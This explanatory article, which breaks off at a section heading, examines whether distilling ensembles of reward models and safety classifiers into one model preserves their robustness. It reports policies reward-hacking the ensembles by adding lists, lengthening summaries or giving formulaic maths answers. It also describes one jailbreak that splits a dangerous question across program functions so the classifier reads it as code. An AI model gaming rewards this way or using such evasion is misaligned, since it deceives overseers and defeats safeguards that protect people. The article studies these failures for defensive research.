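# Does a single distilled model keep the robustness of an ensemble of reward models or safety classifiers?

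## Ensembles, distillation and three kinds of robustness

Developers of large language models use other models to check them. Reward models grade the quality of answers, and developers use the grades to train the language model or to pick its best answer. Safety classifiers estimate whether a conversation is harmful, so that the system can block it. Both make mistakes, which training can exploit to raise the grade and people can exploit to get forbidden answers. Combining the scores of several checking models, called an ensemble, helps because an input that fools one will often fail to fool another, but running them all multiplies the computation. Distillation trains a single model to imitate the ensemble's scores, using roughly as much computation to run as one member. Whether the single model also keeps the ensemble's resistance to being fooled depends on the kind of fooling.

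### Reward models and safety classifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for a better answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built their reward models in the usual way. They took a pretrained language model and replaced its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, with a "scalar head" that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to score the preferred answer higher. The finished models reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation data, so they were wrong at least a quarter of the time.

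Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-K sampling, the language model generates K answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its answers score higher.

A safety classifier estimates how likely a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second reads the answer as the model writes it, and at every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Anthropic later moved to an "exchange classifier", which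 reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the prompt. Either kind of model is called a "monitor" when it serves as a check on another model's outputs or actions.

### Combining scores, and what it costs

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that score the same input. An aggregation rule combines their scores into one. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scalar head and the order of the training examples. They compared three rules: the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores.

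Suppose the five members give an answer the scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 11. The mean is 7, so one faulty member has raised the answer's score by a point. The minimum is 6. The variance is 4. With a penalty weight of 0.5, which worked best in the best-of-K experiments of Coste and colleagues, the third rule gives 7 − 0.5 × 4 = 5. This ranks the answer below one that all five members scored at 6. None of these rules helps if all five members wrongly give the answer an 11, which is called a shared error.

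Safety classifiers combine in a similar way. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares single guard models, which screen prompts, with groups of them. The best single guard cut the success rate of attacks by 79.9%, and four guards together cut it by 95.4%. The four guards had about 34 billion parameters in total, compared with 7 billion for the best single guard, and the loss of usefulness on legitimate requests rose from 9.6% to 11.5%.

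An ensemble of reward models takes more compute than a single model because every member has to score every candidate answer. The largest best-of-K runs by Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, so a five-member ensemble had to produce 62.5 million scores. The members also take up memory, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out.

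An ensemble of safety classifiers uses extra compute for as long as it runs on live traffic. Sharma and colleagues reported that their pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. Five such pairs, with no shared computation, would add about 118%, which is more than the guarded model itself uses. Anthropic has since greatly reduced this overhead. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design, gives Anthropic's estimate as roughly 1% of compute on traffic to the Claude Opus 4.0 model. Much of the saving comes from running the larger classifier less often. In one design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's total compute, so replacing it with five models of the same size would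 make the whole system use about four times as much. A single model with the judgement of five would therefore be most useful as the first screen.

### How distillation works

The idea goes back to *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006). The best classifiers of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large for a hearing aid or a search engine. The paper compressed each ensemble into a single small model, "usually without significant loss in performance". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalised the method and named it distillation.

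The large model or ensemble is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. The developer runs the teacher on a transfer set, a collection of inputs that don't need correct answers attached, and records its scores. These are soft scores, such as 0.83 harmful, where an ordinary label would be just "harmful". The developer then trains the student to reproduce the scores, and afterwards the student runs alone. Ba and Caruana point out in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would make exactly the same mistakes, which matters for safety. The term "distillation" is now often used more broadly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe a shift from copying a teacher's outputs to drawing out particular skills with prompts.

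Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. For a reward model, whose output is already a plain number, the natural choice is the squared error. With N inputs in the transfer set, teacher score t(x) and student score s(x), it is

L = (1/2N) Σ (s(x) − t(x))²

The difference inside the brackets is the imitation error on one input. Squaring it means one error of 2 points adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1 point. Ba and Caruana also used this loss on classifiers, applying it to the logits, the raw scores a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. The conversion loses information. In their example, a teacher gives three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30 on one input and −10, 0 and 10 on another. Both inputs get the same probabilities, even though the teacher scored them quite differently.

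Hinton and colleagues kept the probabilities but softened them first. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the softened probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary conversion, and a higher T pulls the probabilities closer together. Take a classifier with two classes, "harmful" and "harmless", and two prompts on which the logit for "harmful" leads by 4 and by 8. At T = 1 the probabilities of harm are 98.2% and 99.97%, which a student can hardly tell apart. At T = 4 they are 73% and 88%, and the teacher's greater confidence about the second prompt becomes something the student can learn. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

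L = T² Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities, both at temperature T. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this one only by a term that does not depend on the student. Softening shrinks the training signal by a factor of about T², so the loss is multiplied by T² to compensate. When the teacher is an ensemble, pᵢ can be the average of the members' probabilities. After training, the student is used at T = 1.

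The two losses are closely related. Hinton and colleagues showed that their method amounts to minimising the squared error between the student's and teacher's logits when the temperature is very high and each input's logits are centred on zero. They found that intermediate temperatures worked best when the student was much too small to capture everything in the teacher. They also got better results by adding a second loss term, with a lower weight, for matching the correct labels where these exist.

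### Three kinds of robustness

People call a reward model or classifier "robust" when it keeps working under conditions expected to break it. The word covers at least three different conditions.

One kind of robustness is against a policy that is being trained to raise the score. Suppose a hotel trains its chat assistant with a reward model that slightly overrates long replies. After enough training, the assistant writes four paragraphs when a guest asks what time breakfast ends. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Typically the answers improve for a while and then get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. This can happen with an ensemble too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*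 (2026) reports a run in which the reward was the average verdict of four language models, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept increasing.

Another condition is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, as when a spammer writes "fr3e m0ney" to get past a mail filter. The equivalent for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt built to get past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a dangerous question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble them, which made the prompt as a whole look like code to the classifier.

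The last kind is robustness to ordinary distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data even though nobody is trying to fool it. For example, a classifier trained on last year's English chats will get messages containing Portuguese, new slang or the street name of a drug that did not exist when its developers collected the data.

Different errors matter under each of these conditions. Optimisation mostly finds answers that the reward model scores too high, since answers scored too low drop out. A jailbreaker needs harmful requests that score as harmless, and one method that works repeatedly may be enough. Under distribution shift, the frequency of errors in both directions matters, including wrongly refusing a chemistry teacher. Researchers therefore measure the true quality of answers after a given amount of optimisation in the first case, the success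 rate of attacks in the second, and accuracy on unfamiliar data in the third. The conditions sometimes overlap, since an attacker who runs an automated search against a classifier's score is also optimising, though over one prompt at a time.

### The share of the gain retained

Results on such different scales need a common yardstick. The share of the gain retained, a measure introduced here for comparison, is

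share = (student − single model) / (ensemble − single model)

with all three values taken on the same test. The single model should be of the student's size and trained in the ordinary way, without a teacher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the single model scores 60, the ensemble 75 and the distilled student 72. The ensemble gained 15 points, the student kept 12 of them, and the share is 80%. A share of zero means that distillation brought nothing over ordinary training, and a negative share means that the student did worse than the single model. When the ensemble's lead is small the figure becomes unstable, because a little noise in any of the three values can swing it widely.

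Hinton and colleagues made the same calculation for accuracy. On a speech-recognition task, their single model classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%, and the student reached 60.8%, keeping about 86% of the ensemble's gain over the single model. This figure covers only accuracy on that task, so it isn't an overall measure of the student.

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) tested the same kind of student on accuracy and on its behaviour under shift. They distilled the average prediction of 100 image classifiers, trained on a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10, into one model. The error rate was 8.0% for a single model, 6.2% for the ensemble and 6.7% for the student, so the student kept 72% of the gain. They then measured how well each model's uncertainty separated familiar pictures from a collection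 of unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The single model scored 91.3, the ensemble 94.5 and the student 89.0. Because the student scored below the single model, the share of the gain it kept is negative, at −72%. This shortfall is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but the student kept none of the ensemble's advantage.

The two shares can differ for three reasons. First, accuracy tests usually draw on the same kind of inputs as the transfer set, where training has pushed the student towards the teacher, but the loss doesn't directly constrain the student on inputs outside that set. Second, a student trained on the ensemble's average doesn't learn how much the members disagreed, and disagreement is often a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Third, accuracy is an average, whereas optimisation and attacks search for inputs the model gets wrong.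 Suppose a distilled reward model matches its ensemble on 99 answers in 100 and wildly overrates the other one. This error lowers accuracy on a test by at most one percentage point. In best-of-100 sampling, however, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one answer is of the overrated kind, and the system picks such an answer whenever there is one.

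## Why an ensemble is harder to fool than one model

A distilled student can only inherit robustness that its ensemble has. The ensemble's robustness depends mostly on how often its members make the same mistake, and recent measurements suggest they do so fairly often.

### What optimisation does to a single reward model

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Buying enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

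The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. In best-of-K sampling this divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, so drawing 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the rate at which true quality improves at the start and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula from data up to K = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to K = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

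*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It is less clear how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but found no explicit law for it.

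Part of the decline comes from simple selection. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus a random error. An answer with a very high score is then probably a good answer that also had a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in proxy score is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. If averaging several models cut the error variance to a fifth, the real share would rise to 83%. In this simple mathematical model, true quality never falls, however hard we optimise. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors of real reward models must be worse than independent, normally distributed noise.

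### What averaging removes

How far averaging cuts the error variance depends on how similar the members' errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse an ensemble of J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. At ρ = 0 the members' errors are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 1 all members make the same errors. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

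Var(mean error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

The 1/J term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the other term approaches ρ. No number of members can bring the variance below ρσ². Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members that would do equally well:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and a thousand such members are worth just under 2.

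Lower error should also mean better results after optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to derive how quickly averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking.

### How much best-of-K sampling can exploit

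The variance describes the error on a typical answer, but best-of-K sampling picks the highest-scoring of K answers. Afrin and Shihab therefore use the largest error among the K candidates as an upper limit on the overstatement, which is the winning answer's score minus its true quality.

Let z be the ensemble's error on one answer, with an average of zero. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, or more precisely that E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all K errors. It follows that, for any positive λ,

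E[largest error] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

For a single model with σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the bound is √(2 × 6.91), or about 3.72. For an ensemble with normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error from the formula above. The table gives the results for the same σ and K.

| Correlation ρ | Effective members out of 5 | Bound with 5 members | Bound with unlimited members |
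|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

Five independent members cut the bound by more than half, but five members with a correlation of 0.5 cut it by less than a quarter. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. For a single model, raising K from a thousand to a million only increases it from 3.72 to 5.26.

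Actual overstatement is usually well below the bound. When Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors in 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound also assumes that the errors keep behaving this way on the answers the search reaches. This assumption is reasonable when a fixed language model generates the candidates, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning can shift during training towards answers on which the errors are unusually large. A distilled student would also add its own imitation error to the ensemble's error.

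### How similar the members' errors are

In measurements from 2026, the errors of different language models had a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

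Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs of models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, which could make the models look more alike than they are. But on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also ran a test closer to a reward model's job, picking the better of two answers, and found a correlation of 0.44. In that test, the best single model beat the panel, 95.5% to 92.7%.

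Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, report higher correlations for 13 models that rated answers, 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. These are correlations between the models' scores, not their errors. Two accurate judges will give similar scores because some answers are better than others, so the figures are weaker evidence of shared mistakes. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether different judges came close to the reference score on the same answers, and found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53. Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluator models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

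Based on these numbers, real ensembles fall in the middle rows of the table. An ensemble of five might reduce the upper limit on overstatement by a quarter or a third, and a perfect student could match that reduction at best.

### Limiting the damage from one faulty member

Written as formulas, with rⱼ for the score from member j, the three aggregation rules of Coste and colleagues are

mean: R = (1/J) Σ rⱼ

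minimum: R = min rⱼ

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

where λ is now the penalty weight. Suppose all members but one score an answer correctly, and the faulty one overrates it by δ. The mean goes up by δ/J. This has no upper limit, so a policy that learns to push up the faulty member's score can push up the ensemble's score indefinitely. The minimum doesn't move at all. The uncertainty-weighted score changes by

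δ/J − λ(J − 1)δ²/J²

With five members and λ = 0.5, the gain is 0.2δ − 0.08δ². A small overrating still raises the ensemble's score, but by at most 0.125, and an overrating above 2.5 lowers it. So only the mean lets a policy gain without limit by exploiting one faulty member.

The minimum has the opposite weakness, because if a single member wrongly gives a good answer a low score, that becomes the ensemble's score. The minimum also needs scores on a common scale. Training on pairs of answers only teaches a reward model the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so one member may score every answer to some prompt 3 points lower than the others do, and it would then set the minimum for all of those answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near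 zero.

The median avoids both weaknesses as long as fewer than half of the members are faulty. For judges that rate several qualities at once, Acharya and colleagues propose the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' ratings. When they replaced 30% of the ratings with random extremes, the typical error for a panel of three judges was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Without corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean. The choice between mean and median matters less for safety classifiers that output probabilities, since one faulty classifier out of five can shift the mean by at most 0.2.

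Coste and colleagues tested their three rules in 2023 with a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' work. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human raters disagree at about that rate. In best-of-K sampling, the ensembles of five improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 candidates, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

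The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning, where the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough for the ensembles, but with a single reward model they needed 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

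Later comparisons have found smaller differences between the rules. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, while the minimum did worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, including one that used only the best single member, on 120 school mathematics problems with five members and 32 candidate answers per problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the other rules for 7.5% to 10.8%, with no reliable difference from the mean. The test was not very sensitive, because only about 3% of the candidates were correct, but small differences are what one would expect if the members share most of the damaging errors.

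### Errors that every member makes

It would help if an ensemble at least gave some warning of its shared errors. Disagreement between the members can't provide one. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part uⱼ of its own, where the parts are independent of each other. Afrin and Shihab show that

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

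Disagreement between the members doesn't reveal an error they all share. For example, suppose five members all give an essay a 9. The essay may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and all five members overrate it by 4 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside information, such as a human rating or a known correct answer.

A stronger model is a doubtful substitute for such information. If researchers treat its scores as the truth, its random errors look exactly like errors the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab tried two reference models from different families. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

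Researchers noticed early on that disagreement within an ensemble was a weak signal of error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of reward models to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started from the same pretrained model, got a new last layer, and trained on a random half of the data. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which summaries to have labelled next, it worked no better than choosing at random. In a second test, they had a separate model supply the labels so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.36 at best. The researchers suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

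Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation a year later. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on the answers that best-of-K sampling selected, models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more than models from the same run.

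This diversity improved the ensembles. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by best-of-K sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave less than half the gain of varying the pretraining seed, but varying the pretraining seed requires five separate pretraining runs.

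Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately had shared errors, and the policy learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning. In a chat assistant trained for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries and made it copy more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, so there were fewer details to get wrong. In each case, training against the individual members produced the same habit. Eisenstein and colleagues think the policy moves so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

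These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-K sampling. Their measure of true quality may explain some of the difference. If a gold reward model overrates lists, lists count as real quality in the experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. When they replaced their larger reward model with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, they detected more reward hacking.

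Ensemble members from different developers can share exploitable errors too. In the four-evaluator experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward kept rising as accuracy on GSM8K fell. The policy was a Qwen model, graded by its own current version and by fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Each evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average logarithm of the probabilities they gave to "Yes". This rule penalizes a single low probability more than an ordinary mean does. If three evaluators give 90% and the fourth gives 0.1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 16%. One very low probability could therefore have kept the reward for a bad solution low, but the policy found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

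Outside information did help in the same series of experiments. In separate runs, the researchers included the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Including it in 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in 1% prevented most of the collapse.

### Votes among safety classifiers

The same reasoning applies to classifiers that vote. Suppose three safety classifiers each miss 1% of harmful prompts, and the system blocks a prompt when at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the system misses a harmful prompt with probability

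3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that 40% of the time all three give the same verdict, right or wrong, and that otherwise they err independently. This gives their errors a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured for language models, and the miss rate rises to 0.42%. That is still better than 1%, but 14 times worse than with independent errors.

A system stricter than majority voting could block a prompt when any one classifier flags it. If three classifiers each miss 1% of harmful prompts and their errors are independent, this system would miss one harmful prompt in a million. But if each classifier also wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the system would refuse about 3% of them, whereas majority voting would refuse about 0.03%.

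Redundancy also featured in an early proposal for training AI systems through repeated distillation. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a scheme that alternates between combining many copies of a model into a slower, more capable system and training one fast model to do what that system does. Combining copies can make failure more likely. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of failing badly, and one failure spoils the result, the system fails almost 10% of the time. Over several rounds, failure could become nearly certain. Christiano therefore proposed adding a step called reliability amplification, which would use redundant copies to bring the failure rate back down between rounds.

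In his procedure, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. The discussion is necessary because many tasks have more than one good answer, so three reliable copies might make three different proposals. If a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, redundancy can't get the failure rate below 1%. For tasks with several steps, the copies also have to develop a common plan, or the system will depend on whichever copy's plan it followed first. The procedure assumes that no copy is much more capable than the others. In the best case, it would reduce a failure rate of ε to something proportional to ε².

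Reward models and classifiers don't need to negotiate in this way, because a formula can combine their numerical outputs. But they do depend on another of Christiano's assumptions, that failures are rare on every input, not just on average. Attackers look for inputs where failures are common. If three classifiers each have a 60% chance of missing a certain jailbreak, a majority vote misses it 65% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

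## What the student is trained to copy

A developer distilling an ensemble can train the student to copy the members' average score, a more cautious score such as the minimum, or the whole spread of scores. The student learns about the ensemble only through this target. If the target leaves out how much the members disagreed, even a student that copies it perfectly can't lower an answer's score to reflect that disagreement.

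Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 2, 0, −2 | 2 | −2 | 1.24 |

A student trained on the mean learns a score of 2 for both answers, so it can't distinguish them. A student trained on the minimum or the penalised score can prefer answer A, but only if it copies that score accurately. If its imitation errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would still rank B first about 14% of the time with the penalised score, where A leads by 0.76, but almost never with the minimum, where A leads by 4.

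### Copying the average

The most common target is the mean of the members' outputs. It preserves the effect of averaging on the members' errors, and it loses nothing if the original ensemble also ranked answers by their mean score. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) claims that distilling several teachers into one student can therefore cancel the teachers' uncorrelated errors.

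In their proof, Flouro and Chadwick assume that the teachers' errors average to zero and are uncorrelated, and that the target is a weighted average of the teachers' predictions. Under these assumptions, averaging reduces the error variance, as it does for any ensemble with uncorrelated errors. They acknowledge that correlated errors reduce this benefit.

The proof covers the target, however, and not the student. About the student, Flouro and Chadwick show only that a large enough network can match the target on every training input. They leave generalisation and adversarial robustness out of scope and report no experiments. The missing step is the imitation error, which adds to whatever error remains in the target:

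Var(student's error) = Var(target's error) + Var(imitation error) + 2 Cov(target's error, imitation error)

Averaging J members reduces the error variance of a single member by σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, where σ² is the error variance of one member and ρ is the correlation between the members' errors. If the student's imitation error is uncorrelated with the target's error, the student beats a single member only when the variance of its imitation error is smaller than this reduction. For five members, the limit is 0.8σ² when their errors are uncorrelated and 0.48σ² when the correlation is 0.4, which is close to the correlation Kohli measured for language models.

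The claim therefore holds only if the student is large enough to fit the target, the transfer set is similar enough to the inputs in use for the fit to carry over, and the student's imitation errors don't compound the errors left in the target. Imitation errors may sometimes offset the target's errors, because a student that can't reproduce every quirk of its teachers may smooth some out.

The same paper argues that including one safety-trained teacher makes the target safer, since an average is below its highest component. The effect can be small. If four teachers give a harmful next word a probability of 50% and the safety-trained teacher gives it zero, the equally weighted average is still 40%. A developer can give the safety-trained teacher more weight, or use a target that is more sensitive to one teacher that differs from the rest.

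### Copying a cautious score

To distil a minimum or a penalised score, the developer computes it for every input in the transfer set and trains the student to match it using the usual squared error. The student then outputs a cautious score directly. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. reached different conclusions about how much cautious rules help a full ensemble. Neither group trained a student on these scores, so we can't tell from their results how much of any benefit a student would keep.

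Cautious scores are probably harder for a student to learn than the mean. Suppose the scores of five members are independent and normally distributed around a common value, with variance σ². Their mean has variance 0.2σ², but their minimum has variance of about 0.45σ². The minimum depends heavily on whichever member scores lowest, which can change between answers. A penalty based on the variance of the members' scores is noisy too, because a variance estimated from five scores is typically off by about 70% of its true value. The student may smooth out some of this noise if it sees many similar answers.

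Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, distilled a set of reward models straight into the policy, without training a scoring model in between. Their method relies on the fact that a policy contains an implicit reward,

β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β controls how far the policy moves for a given reward. Training compares two answers, y₁ and y₂, and makes the difference between their implicit rewards match the difference between their scores from a reward model r:

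L(r) = average of [r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log(π(y₁)π₀(y₂) / (π(y₂)π₀(y₁)))]²

If the reward model scores the first answer 3 points higher and β is 1, the policy should multiply the odds of the first answer against the second by e³, or about 20. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if the data cover all possible prompts and answers, this gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The developer can compute all the scores once, before training the policy.

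With several reward models, Fisch and colleagues look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. For each reward model, they take the policy's average score minus the starting model's average score. They then look for the policy that makes the lowest of these differences as high as possible, after subtracting a KL penalty. This is less strict than taking the lowest score for every answer, as Coste and colleagues did. The policy can give some answers that one reward model scores very low, as long as its average under that reward model is good.

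In practice, they minimised

L = minᵢ L(rᵢ) + γ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. On each batch of examples, the policy moves towards the reward model that it already matches best. To justify this loss, Fisch and colleagues state that the worst-case solution is always the best policy for one of the reward models in the set, specifically the one closest to the starting model.

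This holds if the set also includes weighted averages of its reward models, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two reward models have exactly opposite preferences. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the best worst-case choice is to keep the starting model, which is not the best policy for either. Keeping it is optimal under their average, which scores all answers equally.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and preference data with a deliberate length bias. An "oracle" reward model, which supplied the labels and later measured quality, preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where the lengths clearly differed. Fisch and colleagues then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

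When the training data favoured shorter summaries or had no length bias, distilling the ensemble generally gave the best policy. Distilling one reward model also beat two standard methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. But when longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model gave the best policy. On a separate dataset of helpfulness preferences with no added bias, the ensemble made almost no difference. The policy distilled from the ensemble beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 65.6% with one reward model.

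The benefit seems to come from how Fisch and colleagues built the ensemble. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models that favoured long ones. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run did not help. Cautious distillation therefore helped against a bias that the researchers knew about and deliberately varied between members, which is easier than guarding against an unknown bias.

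### Copying the spread of reward scores

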